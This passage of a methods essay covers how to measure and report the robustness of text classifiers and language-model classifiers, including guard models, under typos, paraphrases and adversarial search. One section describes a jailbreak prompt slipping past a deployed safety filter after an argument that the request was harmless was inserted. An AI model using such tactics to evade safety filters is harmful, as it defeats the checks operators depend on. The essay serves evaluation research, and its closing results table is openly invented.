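| Gemma-3-4B | 61.07 | 1.130 | 0.927 |

Before calibration, Gemma-3-27B ranks second by accuracy and fifth by log loss. After calibration it ranks third by log loss, and the two rankings differ only in the order of Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-14B. Most of the apparent disagreement came from overconfidence that the models already had on clean text. An evaluator comparing robustness should correct this overconfidence first, and one temperature per model is enough here. For Gemma-3-27B, the temperature fitted on original texts was 2.38, and the one fitted on heavily altered texts was 2.37.

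The two kinds of measure also respond to different repairs. Running a spelling and grammar checker over the heavily altered texts raised accuracy by 0.2 to 0.9 points, which calibration can't do. But the checker lowered Gemma-3-27B's log loss only from 0.897 to 0.879, while calibration lowered it to 0.605.

### What counts as a score when the classifier is a language model

A language model produces text, so an evaluator has to decide what to use as its score. A perturbation can affect the four common choices differently.

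Yu and colleagues use the first option, the likelihood of each candidate answer. They end the prompt with the French for "The correct option is (" and score each possible continuation ("A)", "B)" and so on) by the average log-probability the model assigns to its tokens.

Averaging token log-probabilities instead of adding them can change both the score and the predicted label when the candidate labels differ in length. Suppose "toxic" is one token with a log-probability of −1.2, and "not toxic" is two tokens with log-probabilities of −1.5 and −0.1. Adding gives −1.6 for "not toxic", so the predicted label is "toxic", with a probability of 0.60. Averaging gives −0.8, so the predicted label is "not toxic", with the same probability. Short answer codes of equal length largely avoid this problem.

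An evaluator can also read the probability of the first token directly, without rescaling it across the candidate answers. Suppose a model gives "A" a probability of 0.30, "B" 0.10, and other openings such as "The" 0.60. A's share among the candidates is then 0.75. If a typo lowers A to 0.15 and B to 0.05, A's first-token probability halves, but its share stays at 0.75. The typo has made the model less likely to answer in the expected format without changing how likely A is relative to B.

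Stated confidence is part of the text the model writes, so it can change for reasons unrelated to the internal probabilities, such as a change in reply style.

The last option is to ask the same question many times and count how often each answer appears. This measures the answer a model writes after any reasoning, whereas Yu and colleagues' method involves no written reasoning. A model that reasons first might give a different answer from the one with the highest initial probability, so their accuracy figures may not match what a user of the same models would see.

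Repeated sampling is also imprecise. If a model gives an answer 80% of the time, the share of ten samples with that answer has a standard deviation of 0.13. Detecting a drop of 0.05 in that share at two standard errors would take about 500 sampled answers for the original text and 500 for the perturbed one.

The same probabilities can give different answers, depending on how the answer is calculated. *JevAdvBench* tests typed decision models, which return a probability, an option or a level on a scale instead of free text. For levels, it calculates the probability-weighted average and counts it as correct if it is within half a level of the reference. If a model gives levels 0, 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 0.4, 0, 0.3 and 0.3, the average is 1.5, which counts as correct when the reference is 2. Choosing the most probable level instead would give 0, which is wrong.

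In Kissling and colleagues' comparison, agreement across rewordings was a better guide than the highest probability for some models but not for others. Neither that study nor the French one measures how often a model's most probable label differs from its written answer when the input is perturbed. Two evaluations of one language model are therefore comparable only if they use the same kind of score.

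### Separating the perturbation from random variation

*JevAdvBench* resends the unchanged questions to Jev to measure how much its answers vary without an attack. Of 2,388 such calls, 4 returned a wrong answer, a noise floor of 0.17% (95% interval 0.07% to 0.43%). The attacks flipped 46.3% of Jev's correct decisions, so noise explains almost none of their success. Even the weakest attack, which only reorders the options, flipped 2.4%.

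The benchmark also sends each altered question three times and counts a success only if at least two answers are wrong. If errors were independent and occurred in 0.17% of calls, at least two of the three answers would be wrong for about one in 100,000 questions. But a borderline question that the model gets wrong in half of its calls would still count as a success half the time, so the check on unchanged questions remains necessary.

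Score measures need their own noise baseline, because scores can vary even when every label is right. Suppose the score for an unchanged text is normally distributed across runs with a standard deviation of 0.05. The average absolute difference between two runs is then about 0.056, and an evaluator who compares one original run with one perturbed run could mistake this difference for sensitivity to typos. Averaging over many texts doesn't remove this noise from an absolute measure. Evaluators can account for it by computing the same measure between repeated runs of the original text and reporting it beside the result.

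### Safety classifiers under paraphrase

Pinneri and Louizos measured label flips and score variability in the six guard models. The table shows their results, in percent, before any extra training. They measured accuracy on BeaverTails, a separate set of human-labelled replies.

| Model | Flip rate, average of three groups | Flip rate, confidently safe replies | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 44.5 | 0.25 | 72.5 |
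| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 50.9 | 0.80 | 68.7 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 27.9 | 0.06 | 80.8 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 28.4 | 0.77 | 79.9 |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 29.8 | 0.58 | 47.7 |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 35.0 | 0.49 | 48.0 |

The average gives equal weight to confidently unsafe, ambiguous and confidently safe replies, however many there are of each. If 950 of 1,000 replies were confidently safe, 40 ambiguous and 10 confidently unsafe, the larger Llama Guard would flip on about 41 of them, or 4.1%, whereas its average is 44.5%. The weighting also affects the ranking, since the smaller Granite model is second by the average but fifth on confidently safe replies.

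Both ShieldGemma models have lower average flip rates than the Llama Guard models, yet they label fewer than half of the BeaverTails replies correctly.

Pinneri and Louizos trained the models to score paraphrases alike, and scores then varied about 58% less across paraphrases. They also tested replies in styles that the training hadn't included, such as legal language and pirate talk, and concluded that the gains carried over. Label flips did fall for all six models among confidently unsafe replies. But among confidently safe replies, flips rose for three of the six, for example from 18.9% to 26.9% for the larger Granite model. Training can move replies from one group to another, so the before and after figures don't cover exactly the same replies. Still, a large fall in score variability on familiar paraphrases doesn't guarantee fewer flips on unfamiliar ones.

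One of their examples shows a change that both kinds of measure miss. Before training, the larger Llama Guard gave a demeaning remark about women and computer science a safety score of 0.94, and a paraphrase of it 0.90. After training, the scores were 0.44 and 0.40. The paraphrase lowered the score by 0.04 both times without changing the label, but training changed the model's verdict on the remark from safe to unsafe. Robustness measures only compare a model's outputs with each other, so someone choosing between two versions of a model also needs to check which verdict is right.

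### Choosing a measure by use

Which ranking to trust depends on what happens to the classifier's output.

| Use | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Automatic decisions at a fixed threshold | Flip rate at that threshold, separately for each direction |
| Ranking texts | Share of pairs whose order changes |
| Abstention, where the classifier declines uncertain cases | Share of decisions still above the confidence cutoff, and the error rate among them |
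| Human review | Number of cases sent to reviewers, and calibration of the confidence they see |

A score change affects an automatic decision only if it crosses the threshold. *JevAdvBench* includes a test of a deployed filter that uses Jev to score messages from 0 to 3 and blocks those that score 2 or higher. A known jailbreak prompt scored 2.5, and the filter blocked it. After the researchers inserted an argument that the request was harmless, the score fell to 1.8 and the filter let the message through. If the score had fallen by the same amount from 2.9, it would have been 2.2, and the filter would still have blocked the message.

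The flip rate has to use the operator's own threshold. If the operator hasn't chosen one, the evaluator can report flip rates over the plausible range. The evaluator should also separate flips by direction, because letting a jailbreak through and blocking a harmless message usually do different amounts of harm.

When moderators read the most suspicious comments first, only the order of the scores matters. A perturbation that lowers every score by 0.20 causes a large average change but leaves the order intact. Another perturbation might swap the order of two comments by moving their scores from 0.62 and 0.60 to 0.59 and 0.61, even though the average change is only 0.02 and no label flips at a threshold of 0.5. Changing the temperature also preserves the order of texts when there are two categories, so a measure based on order can compare models without calibrating them first. With three or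 more categories, changing the temperature can alter which of two texts has the higher score.

Abstention gives the clearest disagreement between models on text. *JevAdvBench* simulates a service that acts on a decision only if the model's confidence is at least 0.8 and passes all other decisions to a person. It includes only decisions that were correct and confident before the attack. The attacks were developed against Jev and then reused on the other models.

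| Model | Correct decisions flipped (%) | Still above the cutoff (%) | Wrong among those (%) | Wrong automatic decisions, of all attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 46.3 | 58.7 | 23.5 | 13.8 |
| Open-Jev-9B | 45.5 | 72.2 | 28.5 | 20.6 |
| Kev-4B | 41.7 | 51.0 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| StartLux 4B-Instant | 39.4 | 70.7 | 25.3 | 17.9 |

StartLux has a slightly lower flip rate than Kev-4B, but the service would take about seven times as many wrong actions with StartLux. When an attack changes Kev-4B's answer, its confidence usually drops too, so the cutoff catches most of its errors. The two flip rates have overlapping margins of error and cover some question types that the other columns leave out, but neither fact could plausibly explain a sevenfold gap.

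The French results show a similar difference without an attacker. On the heavily altered texts, Gemma-3-27B was slightly more accurate than Qwen3-14B (78.0% compared with 77.1%). But it was wrong with at least 80% confidence on 16.9% of questions, compared with 7.9% for Qwen3-14B. These confidence scores are uncalibrated, so an operator could reduce the gap by calibrating both models before setting the cutoff.

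An overall calibration error can hide poor calibration near the cutoff. Qwen3-14B's overall calibration error fell from 6.5% on the original texts to 6.0% on the heavily altered ones. But among its predictions with 40% to 50% confidence, accuracy fell from 51% to 34% while average confidence stayed near 46%. An operator whose cutoff is in that range needs the error rate for that range rather than the average over all predictions.

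An attack can overload human reviewers without producing any wrong labels, and a flip rate does not measure this. For Jev, 41.3% of the attacked decisions in the table fell below the cutoff, compared with 0.6% when the texts were unchanged. If a service makes 1,000 such decisions a day and its staff can check 100, reviewers would normally see about six, but 413 if an attacker altered every text. Raising the cutoff to 0.99 reduces the error rate among Jev's automatic decisions to 7.9%, but leaves only 37.7% of all decisions automatic.

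Reviewers may also see the model's confidence score. Obadinma and colleagues cite user studies in which people relied more on a model when its confidence was high, and lost trust after only a few confident errors. When reviewers see the score, an evaluator should measure calibration on the perturbed texts that reach them. These are mostly low-confidence cases, and a model can be badly calibrated on them even if it is well calibrated overall.

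## How should results be reported across models and datasets?

Even with a well-chosen measure, an evaluator can rank two models in opposite orders from the same predictions, depending on which denominator they use and how they combine the datasets.

### What each percentage is a share of

Suppose an attack lowers model A's accuracy from 95% to 76% and model B's from 80% to 68%. The attack targets only texts that the model first classified correctly, so the model's original errors remain errors after the attack.

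| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after perturbation | 76% | 68% | A |
| Attack success rate, among texts first classified correctly | 19/95 = 20% | 12/80 = 15% | B |
| Wrong predictions after the attack, among all texts | 24% | 32% | A |

The last row can also be called "attack success rate". *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), a paper about attacks on image classifiers, gives a formula that divides by all inputs, so an input that the model misclassified before the attack counts as a success. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) divides only by the inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack, as the second row does. Two papers could therefore test A and B in the same way, use the same term, and disagree about which model is more robust.

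Accuracy after perturbation matters to anyone running a classifier on altered texts, because the errors it already made on the original texts cause harm too. The success rate in the second row measures how often an attacker can overturn a correct decision. An evaluator should report both, along with accuracy on the original texts.

*Tougher Text, Smarter Models* and *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) report all three, plus the average number of queries and the relative drop in accuracy. If the attack skips texts the model already misclassifies, the relative drop equals the success rate. With fixed rules, the two can differ because some edits turn wrong answers into right ones.

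The attack success rates for A and B also cover different texts. Suppose that, out of 100 texts, B classifies 80 correctly and A classifies the same 80 plus another 15 correctly. If the attack flips A's predictions on 8 of the shared 80 and 11 of the other 15, its success rate against A is 20% overall but only 10% on the shared texts, which is lower than B's 15%. A's overall rate is higher than B's because it includes fragile texts that B misclassified before the attack. An evaluator can check for this by also computing the success rate on the texts that both models classified correctly before the attack.

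Some classifiers assign several labels to one text. *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (2026) defines the success rate as the share of correctly assigned labels that the model drops after perturbation. This rate stays at zero if an edit only makes the model add a wrong label. The paper also reports F1, which would fall in that case because it accounts for both missed and wrongly added labels.

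The number of texts behind a percentage can be much smaller than the size of the dataset. *DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks on Jev and similar decision models. One task has 14 texts, and the success rate against a model called OpenJEV is 12.5%. That must be one success among the eight texts that OpenJEV got right before the attack. Another task has three texts, and no attack on them succeeded. Even if the true success rate were 63%, three texts would show no successes about 5% of the time. Printing the counts beside the percentages makes these small samples visible.

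Pooling the perturbed versions also changes the weights, because texts with more versions count for more. If all nine versions of one text succeed and the only version of another fails, the pooled rate is 90%, while averaging the two texts' rates gives 50%.

### Same texts or same effort

With fixed rules, every model can receive identical texts. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, sampled 200 texts from each of three datasets and perturbed each text in 18 ways. They gave the same pairs of original and perturbed texts to BERT, RoBERTa and four large language models. They define a "flip" as a change in the word that matters most to a prediction, not a change in the label, so their flip rates aren't comparable with those of a label test. But the design would also suit a label test.

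A search produces different texts for each model, so the evaluator has to keep the search conditions the same across models, including the query budget, the permitted edits and the stopping rule. Cinà and colleagues note that some attacks restart several times or tune their own settings, which gives them an advantage when nobody limits the computation. Their benchmark for image attacks, AttackBench, counts every query and keeps the best result found within the budget.

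The stopping rule matters most for score measures. TextFooler stops at the first flip, when the correct label's probability has just fallen below another label's. With two categories, a model that starts at 0.95 and one that starts at 0.65 might both stop at 0.48, which gives drops of 0.47 and 0.17. The more confident model shows the larger drop because it started further from the boundary. To compare score changes under a search, an evaluator should let the search use its full budget on every text and keep the version with the lowest probability for the correct label.

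An evaluator should name the attack, the software library and its version, and list any settings they changed, because implementations of the same attack differ. AttackBench rates each attack by how close it comes to the best combined result of all the attacks tested. On one image dataset, the same attack scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. These gaps often came from small differences, such as the number of restarts.

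Official guidance offers only partial help. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Its *Best Practice* (2026) advises evaluators to score every model's outputs in the same way, but allows prompts to differ between models if the aim is to find the best each can do. By the same logic, a search for the worst each model can do may adapt its texts to that model. The guidance names two general toolkits that come with many public benchmarks, Inspect and Moonshot, but excludes adversarial testing from its scope. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards agency NIST requested comments on a draft guide to automated benchmarks for language models in general, which includes a section on analysing and reporting results.

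### Trying texts found on one model on others

Running the search on one model and giving the resulting texts to all the others restores a shared test set. Lan and colleagues did this with 10,093 perturbed texts made from 1,332 originals. Most of the perturbed texts came from searches that used Jev's scores. To check the texts, two language models answered each perturbed question without seeing the reference answer. A text passed only if both models gave the reference answer. The table shows the percentage of correctly classified originals that had at least one successful perturbed version.

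| Model | All successes | Successes that passed the check |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 69.7 | 36.6 |
| Liquid D1 | 51.9 | 19.5 |
| KEV | 49.1 | 20.0 |
| AutoTrust | 48.8 | 12.5 |
| OpenJEV | 45.4 | 12.8 |
| Bosun | 38.9 | 22.5 |

The searches targeted Jev, so its high attack success rates don't show that it is the least robust model. On one robotics task, the attacks that passed the check succeeded on 68.2% of texts for Jev and at most 7.3% for any other model. A search that targeted one of the other models might reverse this pattern.

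The other five models are easier to compare with each other, but their order depends on whether the check has been applied. Bosun has the lowest success rate of the five before the check and the highest after it. The rates also have different denominators, because each model's rate covers only the texts that the model originally classified correctly.

A model that resembles the source may share its weaknesses and so look worse than an unrelated model of equal robustness. This effect isn't obvious here, since AutoTrust has the lowest rate after the check even though its developers trained part of it to imitate Jev.

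For their final test set, Lan and colleagues favoured texts that fooled more of these six models. They then tested 30 models on it, including 24 that they hadn't used to select the texts. It is fair in this respect to compare those 24 with each other, but not with the first six.

To compare two models fairly, an evaluator can search on a third model, or search on each of the two and test both on all the texts found. A low success rate on texts found on other models still can't replace a search on the model itself.

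### How precise a difference is

Suppose a model classifies 70% of 1,000 perturbed texts correctly, with one version per original. The usual 95% confidence interval is

$$0.70 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{1000}} = 0.70 \pm 0.028$$

or about 67.2% to 72.8%. What this interval describes is easy to mistake. NIST's *New Report* distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. A classifier that always gives the same text the same label has a benchmark accuracy of exactly 70% here. The 2.8 points describe how far its accuracy on other texts of the same kind might differ. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

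Comparing two models' separate intervals wastes information if both models classified the same texts. Let $b$ be the number of texts that only the first model gets right, and $c$ the number that only the second gets right. The difference in accuracy $d$ and its standard error are

$$d = \frac{b-c}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{SE}(d) = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{N}}$$

Suppose the models score 72% and 70% on 1,000 texts, with $b = 50$ and $c = 30$. The difference is 2 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 3.7. If the evaluator ignored the pairing, the interval would run from −2.0 to 6.0 and the difference would look like chance. The paired interval is narrower because pairing removes the error contributed by texts that both models get right or both get wrong, which don't show which model is better.

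Versions of the same text are not independent, and treating them as if they were can make an interval too narrow. Zhang and colleagues found that BERT's most important word changed in 59.0% of cases on IMDB film reviews, with an interval from 57.4% to 60.7%. That width would fit 3,600 independent cases, but the cases were 18 versions each of 200 reviews. If all the versions of a review behaved alike, the interval would be about 6.8 points either way instead of 1.7. The right width is somewhere between the two. Their main comparison would hold even with the wider interval, since the figure for the smaller Qwen model was 16.8%.

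The paired bootstrap handles both problems and works for any measure:

1. Draw as many texts as the test set contains from the original texts at random, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. For each text drawn, keep all its perturbed versions and both models' results on them.
3. Recalculate the difference between the models.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

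The method also works for a search, because both models start from the same original texts even when the perturbed versions differ. If some originals are related, the evaluator should sample them as a group. Yu and colleagues did this with questions that shared a source, such as a reading passage.

A claim about a type of model, rather than two particular models, needs to account for how much results vary between models and between training runs. Kalita and Singh included this variation in their intervals by resampling combinations of model and dataset, then the random seeds within each combination, then the images within each run.

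Comparing two models on eight kinds of change, three datasets and two settings makes 48 comparisons. If the models were equally robust and the comparisons independent, the chance of at least one "significant" difference at the 5% level would be $1 - 0.95^{48}$, or 91%. The Holm correction, which Yu and colleagues used, limits this risk. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with $0.05/m$, $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, stopping at the first that is too large. With p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.030 and 0.040, the limits are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. The first two count as significant. The third is above its limit, so the fourth doesn't count either, even though it is below its own limit.

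An evaluator can also check beforehand whether the test set is large enough. If two models disagree on 8% of texts, detecting a true difference of 2 percentage points with 80% probability takes about 1,560 texts. Adding more versions of the same 200 texts might never make that difference detectable with the same probability.

### Making scores comparable

Evaluators who report a score-based measure need to describe how they obtained the scores. When a label consists of several tokens, Zhang and colleagues combine the token scores by a fixed rule and give the sum of the log-probabilities as an example. Yu and colleagues use the average, so the two papers' scores may differ for reasons unrelated to the perturbation.

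The log loss from guessing depends on the number of categories. A model that gives every category the same probability has a log loss of 0.69 with two categories and 1.61 with five. A rise of 0.1 is therefore 14% of the guessing level with two categories and 6% with five, so averaging the two rises would mix different scales.

Calibration also needs a common procedure. For each model, the evaluator can fit one temperature on a separate set of original texts, apply it to both the original and the perturbed test texts, and report the change in score between them with and without calibration. The uncalibrated change describes the model as users receive it, and the calibrated change shows how much remains after correcting for general overconfidence. Fitting a new temperature on the perturbed texts would not reflect typical use, because an operator rarely has labelled examples of the perturbation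 in advance.

The evaluator should also state whether the result is for the model alone or for a system built around it. In the French experiments of Yu and colleagues, a spelling checker and calibration together lowered Gemma-3-27B's log loss on the heavily altered texts from 0.897 to 0.592. Comparing 0.592 with another model's uncorrected result would mix the effect of these corrections with the difference between the models.

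### Curves and datasets before averages

RobTest's reports are a useful example of what to show first. Each kind of change has its own page, with a curve and a table of the model's scores at every perturbation degree, for both settings and for both the average and worst-case estimates. Readers can see whether a model's scores decline steadily or drop sharply after only a slight perturbation.

The reports then reduce each curve to one final score and plot the scores on a radar chart, with one axis for each kind of change. This summary is much weaker than the curves because RobTest measures the degree of change in character edits, words or embeddings, depending on the kind of change. Equal scores on the synonym and syntax axes therefore don't mean equal robustness.

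The shape on a radar chart can also mislead, because its area depends on the order of the axes. With four axes and scores of 1, 1, 0.2 and 0.2 in that order, the area is 0.72. If the high and low scores alternate, it is 0.40. A bar chart with intervals would avoid this problem.

Chen and colleagues conclude from the chart that RoBERTa-base often fails on unusual sentence structures, and they advise developers to improve how it handles syntax. But their annotators judged most of the successful syntax changes invalid, so the low score may mostly reflect bad paraphrases. Reporting the validity rate beside each score would warn readers about this.

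Averages can also hide which changes reduce accuracy. On the heavily altered French texts, none of the six models lost more than 1.79 points of accuracy overall, but keyboard typos alone lowered their accuracy by 0.89 to 4.02 points.

The choice of changes also affects rankings. Kalita and Singh ranked image classifiers by their combined stability score for all six mild changes, then ranked them again using fewer changes and compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ. Kendall's τ is the share of classifier pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so it is 1 for identical rankings and 0 when half the pairs are reversed.

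| Changes used | Average τ with the ranking from all six | Share of pairs in the same order, if there are no ties |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.44 | 72% |
| Three | 0.68 | 84% |
| Five | 0.88 | 94% |

Ranking the models by a single change therefore reversed the order of more than a quarter of the pairs. These figures probably overstate how well two independent evaluations would agree, because each smaller set of changes is part of the full set. The experiment used images, and its score mixes labels with confidence, so the values may not hold for text. But an evaluator can easily run the same check by leaving out one kind of change at a time and reporting whether the order of the models stays the same.

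One of the six changes, a two-degree rotation, left every pixel the same in one dataset's small retinal images. This added a perfect result to that dataset's average.

The weight given to each dataset can change which model looks more robust. Suppose an attack succeeds on 10% of 1,000 reviews for model A and 12% for model B, and on 40% of 50 medical texts for A and 20% for B. Pooling all the texts gives success rates of 11.4% for A and 12.4% for B, so A looks better. Weighting the datasets equally gives 25% for A and 16% for B, so B looks better. Average ranks produce a tie because they ignore the size of each difference. None of these summaries is clearly right unless the evaluator knows how often each type of text will occur in use.

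The results of Lan and colleagues show that a pooled success rate can hide large differences between models. After the label check, the attacks succeeded on 12.8% of texts overall for OpenJEV and 12.5% for AutoTrust. In one task, which asks the model whether a text contains a malicious instruction, the rates were 36.0% and 2.7%. Someone choosing a model to screen for such instructions would need the rates for that task rather than the overall rates.

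### A specimen table

The following results are invented. They compare two classifiers, Alder and Birch, on 1,000 film reviews with two categories and 1,000 news articles with four. The evaluator would state these conditions above the table:

- Both settings put typos in 10% of the words. The fixed rules produce 20 versions of each text, the same ones for both models.
- The search has 200 queries per text and may make the same edits as the rules. It continues after a flip and keeps the version with the lowest probability for the correct label. It runs on calibrated copies of the models.
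- The scores are softmax probabilities over the labels. Each model has one temperature per dataset, fitted on 500 separate original texts.
- Annotators judged 97% of a sample of the rule-made texts valid, and 95% of the successful search-made texts for each model.
- Success rates cover texts that the model first classified correctly. For the rules, they are averages over versions.
- The intervals come from a paired bootstrap over original texts.

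Each pair of numbers gives Alder first and Birch second, and each difference is Alder minus Birch with its 95% interval.

| Measure | Reviews | Difference | News | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts: accuracy (%) | 94.0 / 88.0 | 6.0 (4.1 to 7.9) | 92.0 / 91.0 | 1.0 (−0.6 to 2.6) |
| Original texts: log loss, calibrated | 0.17 / 0.30 | −0.13 (−0.16 to −0.10) | 0.25 / 0.27 | −0.02 (−0.05 to 0.01) |
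| Rules: accuracy (%) | 90.5 / 85.9 | 4.6 (2.8 to 6.4) | 89.7 / 86.2 | 3.5 (1.7 to 5.3) |
| Rules: success rate (%) | 5.0 / 4.0 | 1.0 (−0.3 to 2.3) | 3.0 / 6.0 | −3.0 (−4.4 to −1.6) |
| Rules: rise in log loss, uncalibrated | 0.09 / 0.05 | 0.04 (0.02 to 0.06) | 0.06 / 0.11 | −0.05 (−0.07 to −0.03) |
| Rules: rise in log loss, calibrated | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.00 (−0.01 to 0.01) | 0.04 / 0.09 | −0.05 (−0.07 to −0.03) |
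| Search: accuracy (%) | 61.1 / 61.6 | −0.5 (−3.9 to 2.9) | 69.0 / 54.6 | 14.4 (11.0 to 17.8) |
| Search: success rate (%) | 35.0 / 30.0 | 5.0 (1.1 to 8.9) | 25.0 / 40.0 | −15.0 (−18.6 to −11.4) |
| Search: success rate on texts both models first got right (%) | 30.5 / 29.1 | 1.4 (−2.5 to 5.3) | 23.4 / 39.3 | −15.9 (−19.5 to −12.3) |
| Search: rise in log loss, uncalibrated | 0.92 / 0.50 | 0.42 (0.33 to 0.51) | 0.66 / 0.93 | −0.27 (−0.35 to −0.19) |
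| Search: rise in log loss, calibrated | 0.58 / 0.44 | 0.14 (0.08 to 0.20) | 0.48 / 0.81 | −0.33 (−0.41 to −0.25) |

Alder is more accurate than Birch on the original film reviews and stays ahead when the typos are random. When a search places the typos, the two models are about equally accurate. The search overturns 35% of Alder's correct answers and 30% of Birch's, but most of that gap comes from reviews that Birch got wrong from the start. On the 860 reviews that both models first got right, the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

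Before calibration, random typos raise Alder's log loss on the reviews by almost twice as much as Birch's. After calibration, both rise by the same amount, so the gap came from Alder's overconfidence. Under the search, Alder's calibrated log loss still rises more than Birch's, but it starts lower. The final values are 0.75 for Alder and 0.74 for Birch, which agrees with their nearly equal accuracy.

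The two models can't be told apart on the original news articles, but Alder is more robust in both settings and by both kinds of measure, with a much wider gap under the search. Alder is therefore the better choice for sorting news. It is also the better choice for sorting reviews if the user expects ordinary typos, but these results give no reason to prefer either model against an attacker who can query it. Averaging the two datasets would give Alder 65.1% accuracy under the search and Birch 58.1%, but that seven-point lead comes entirely from the news articles.
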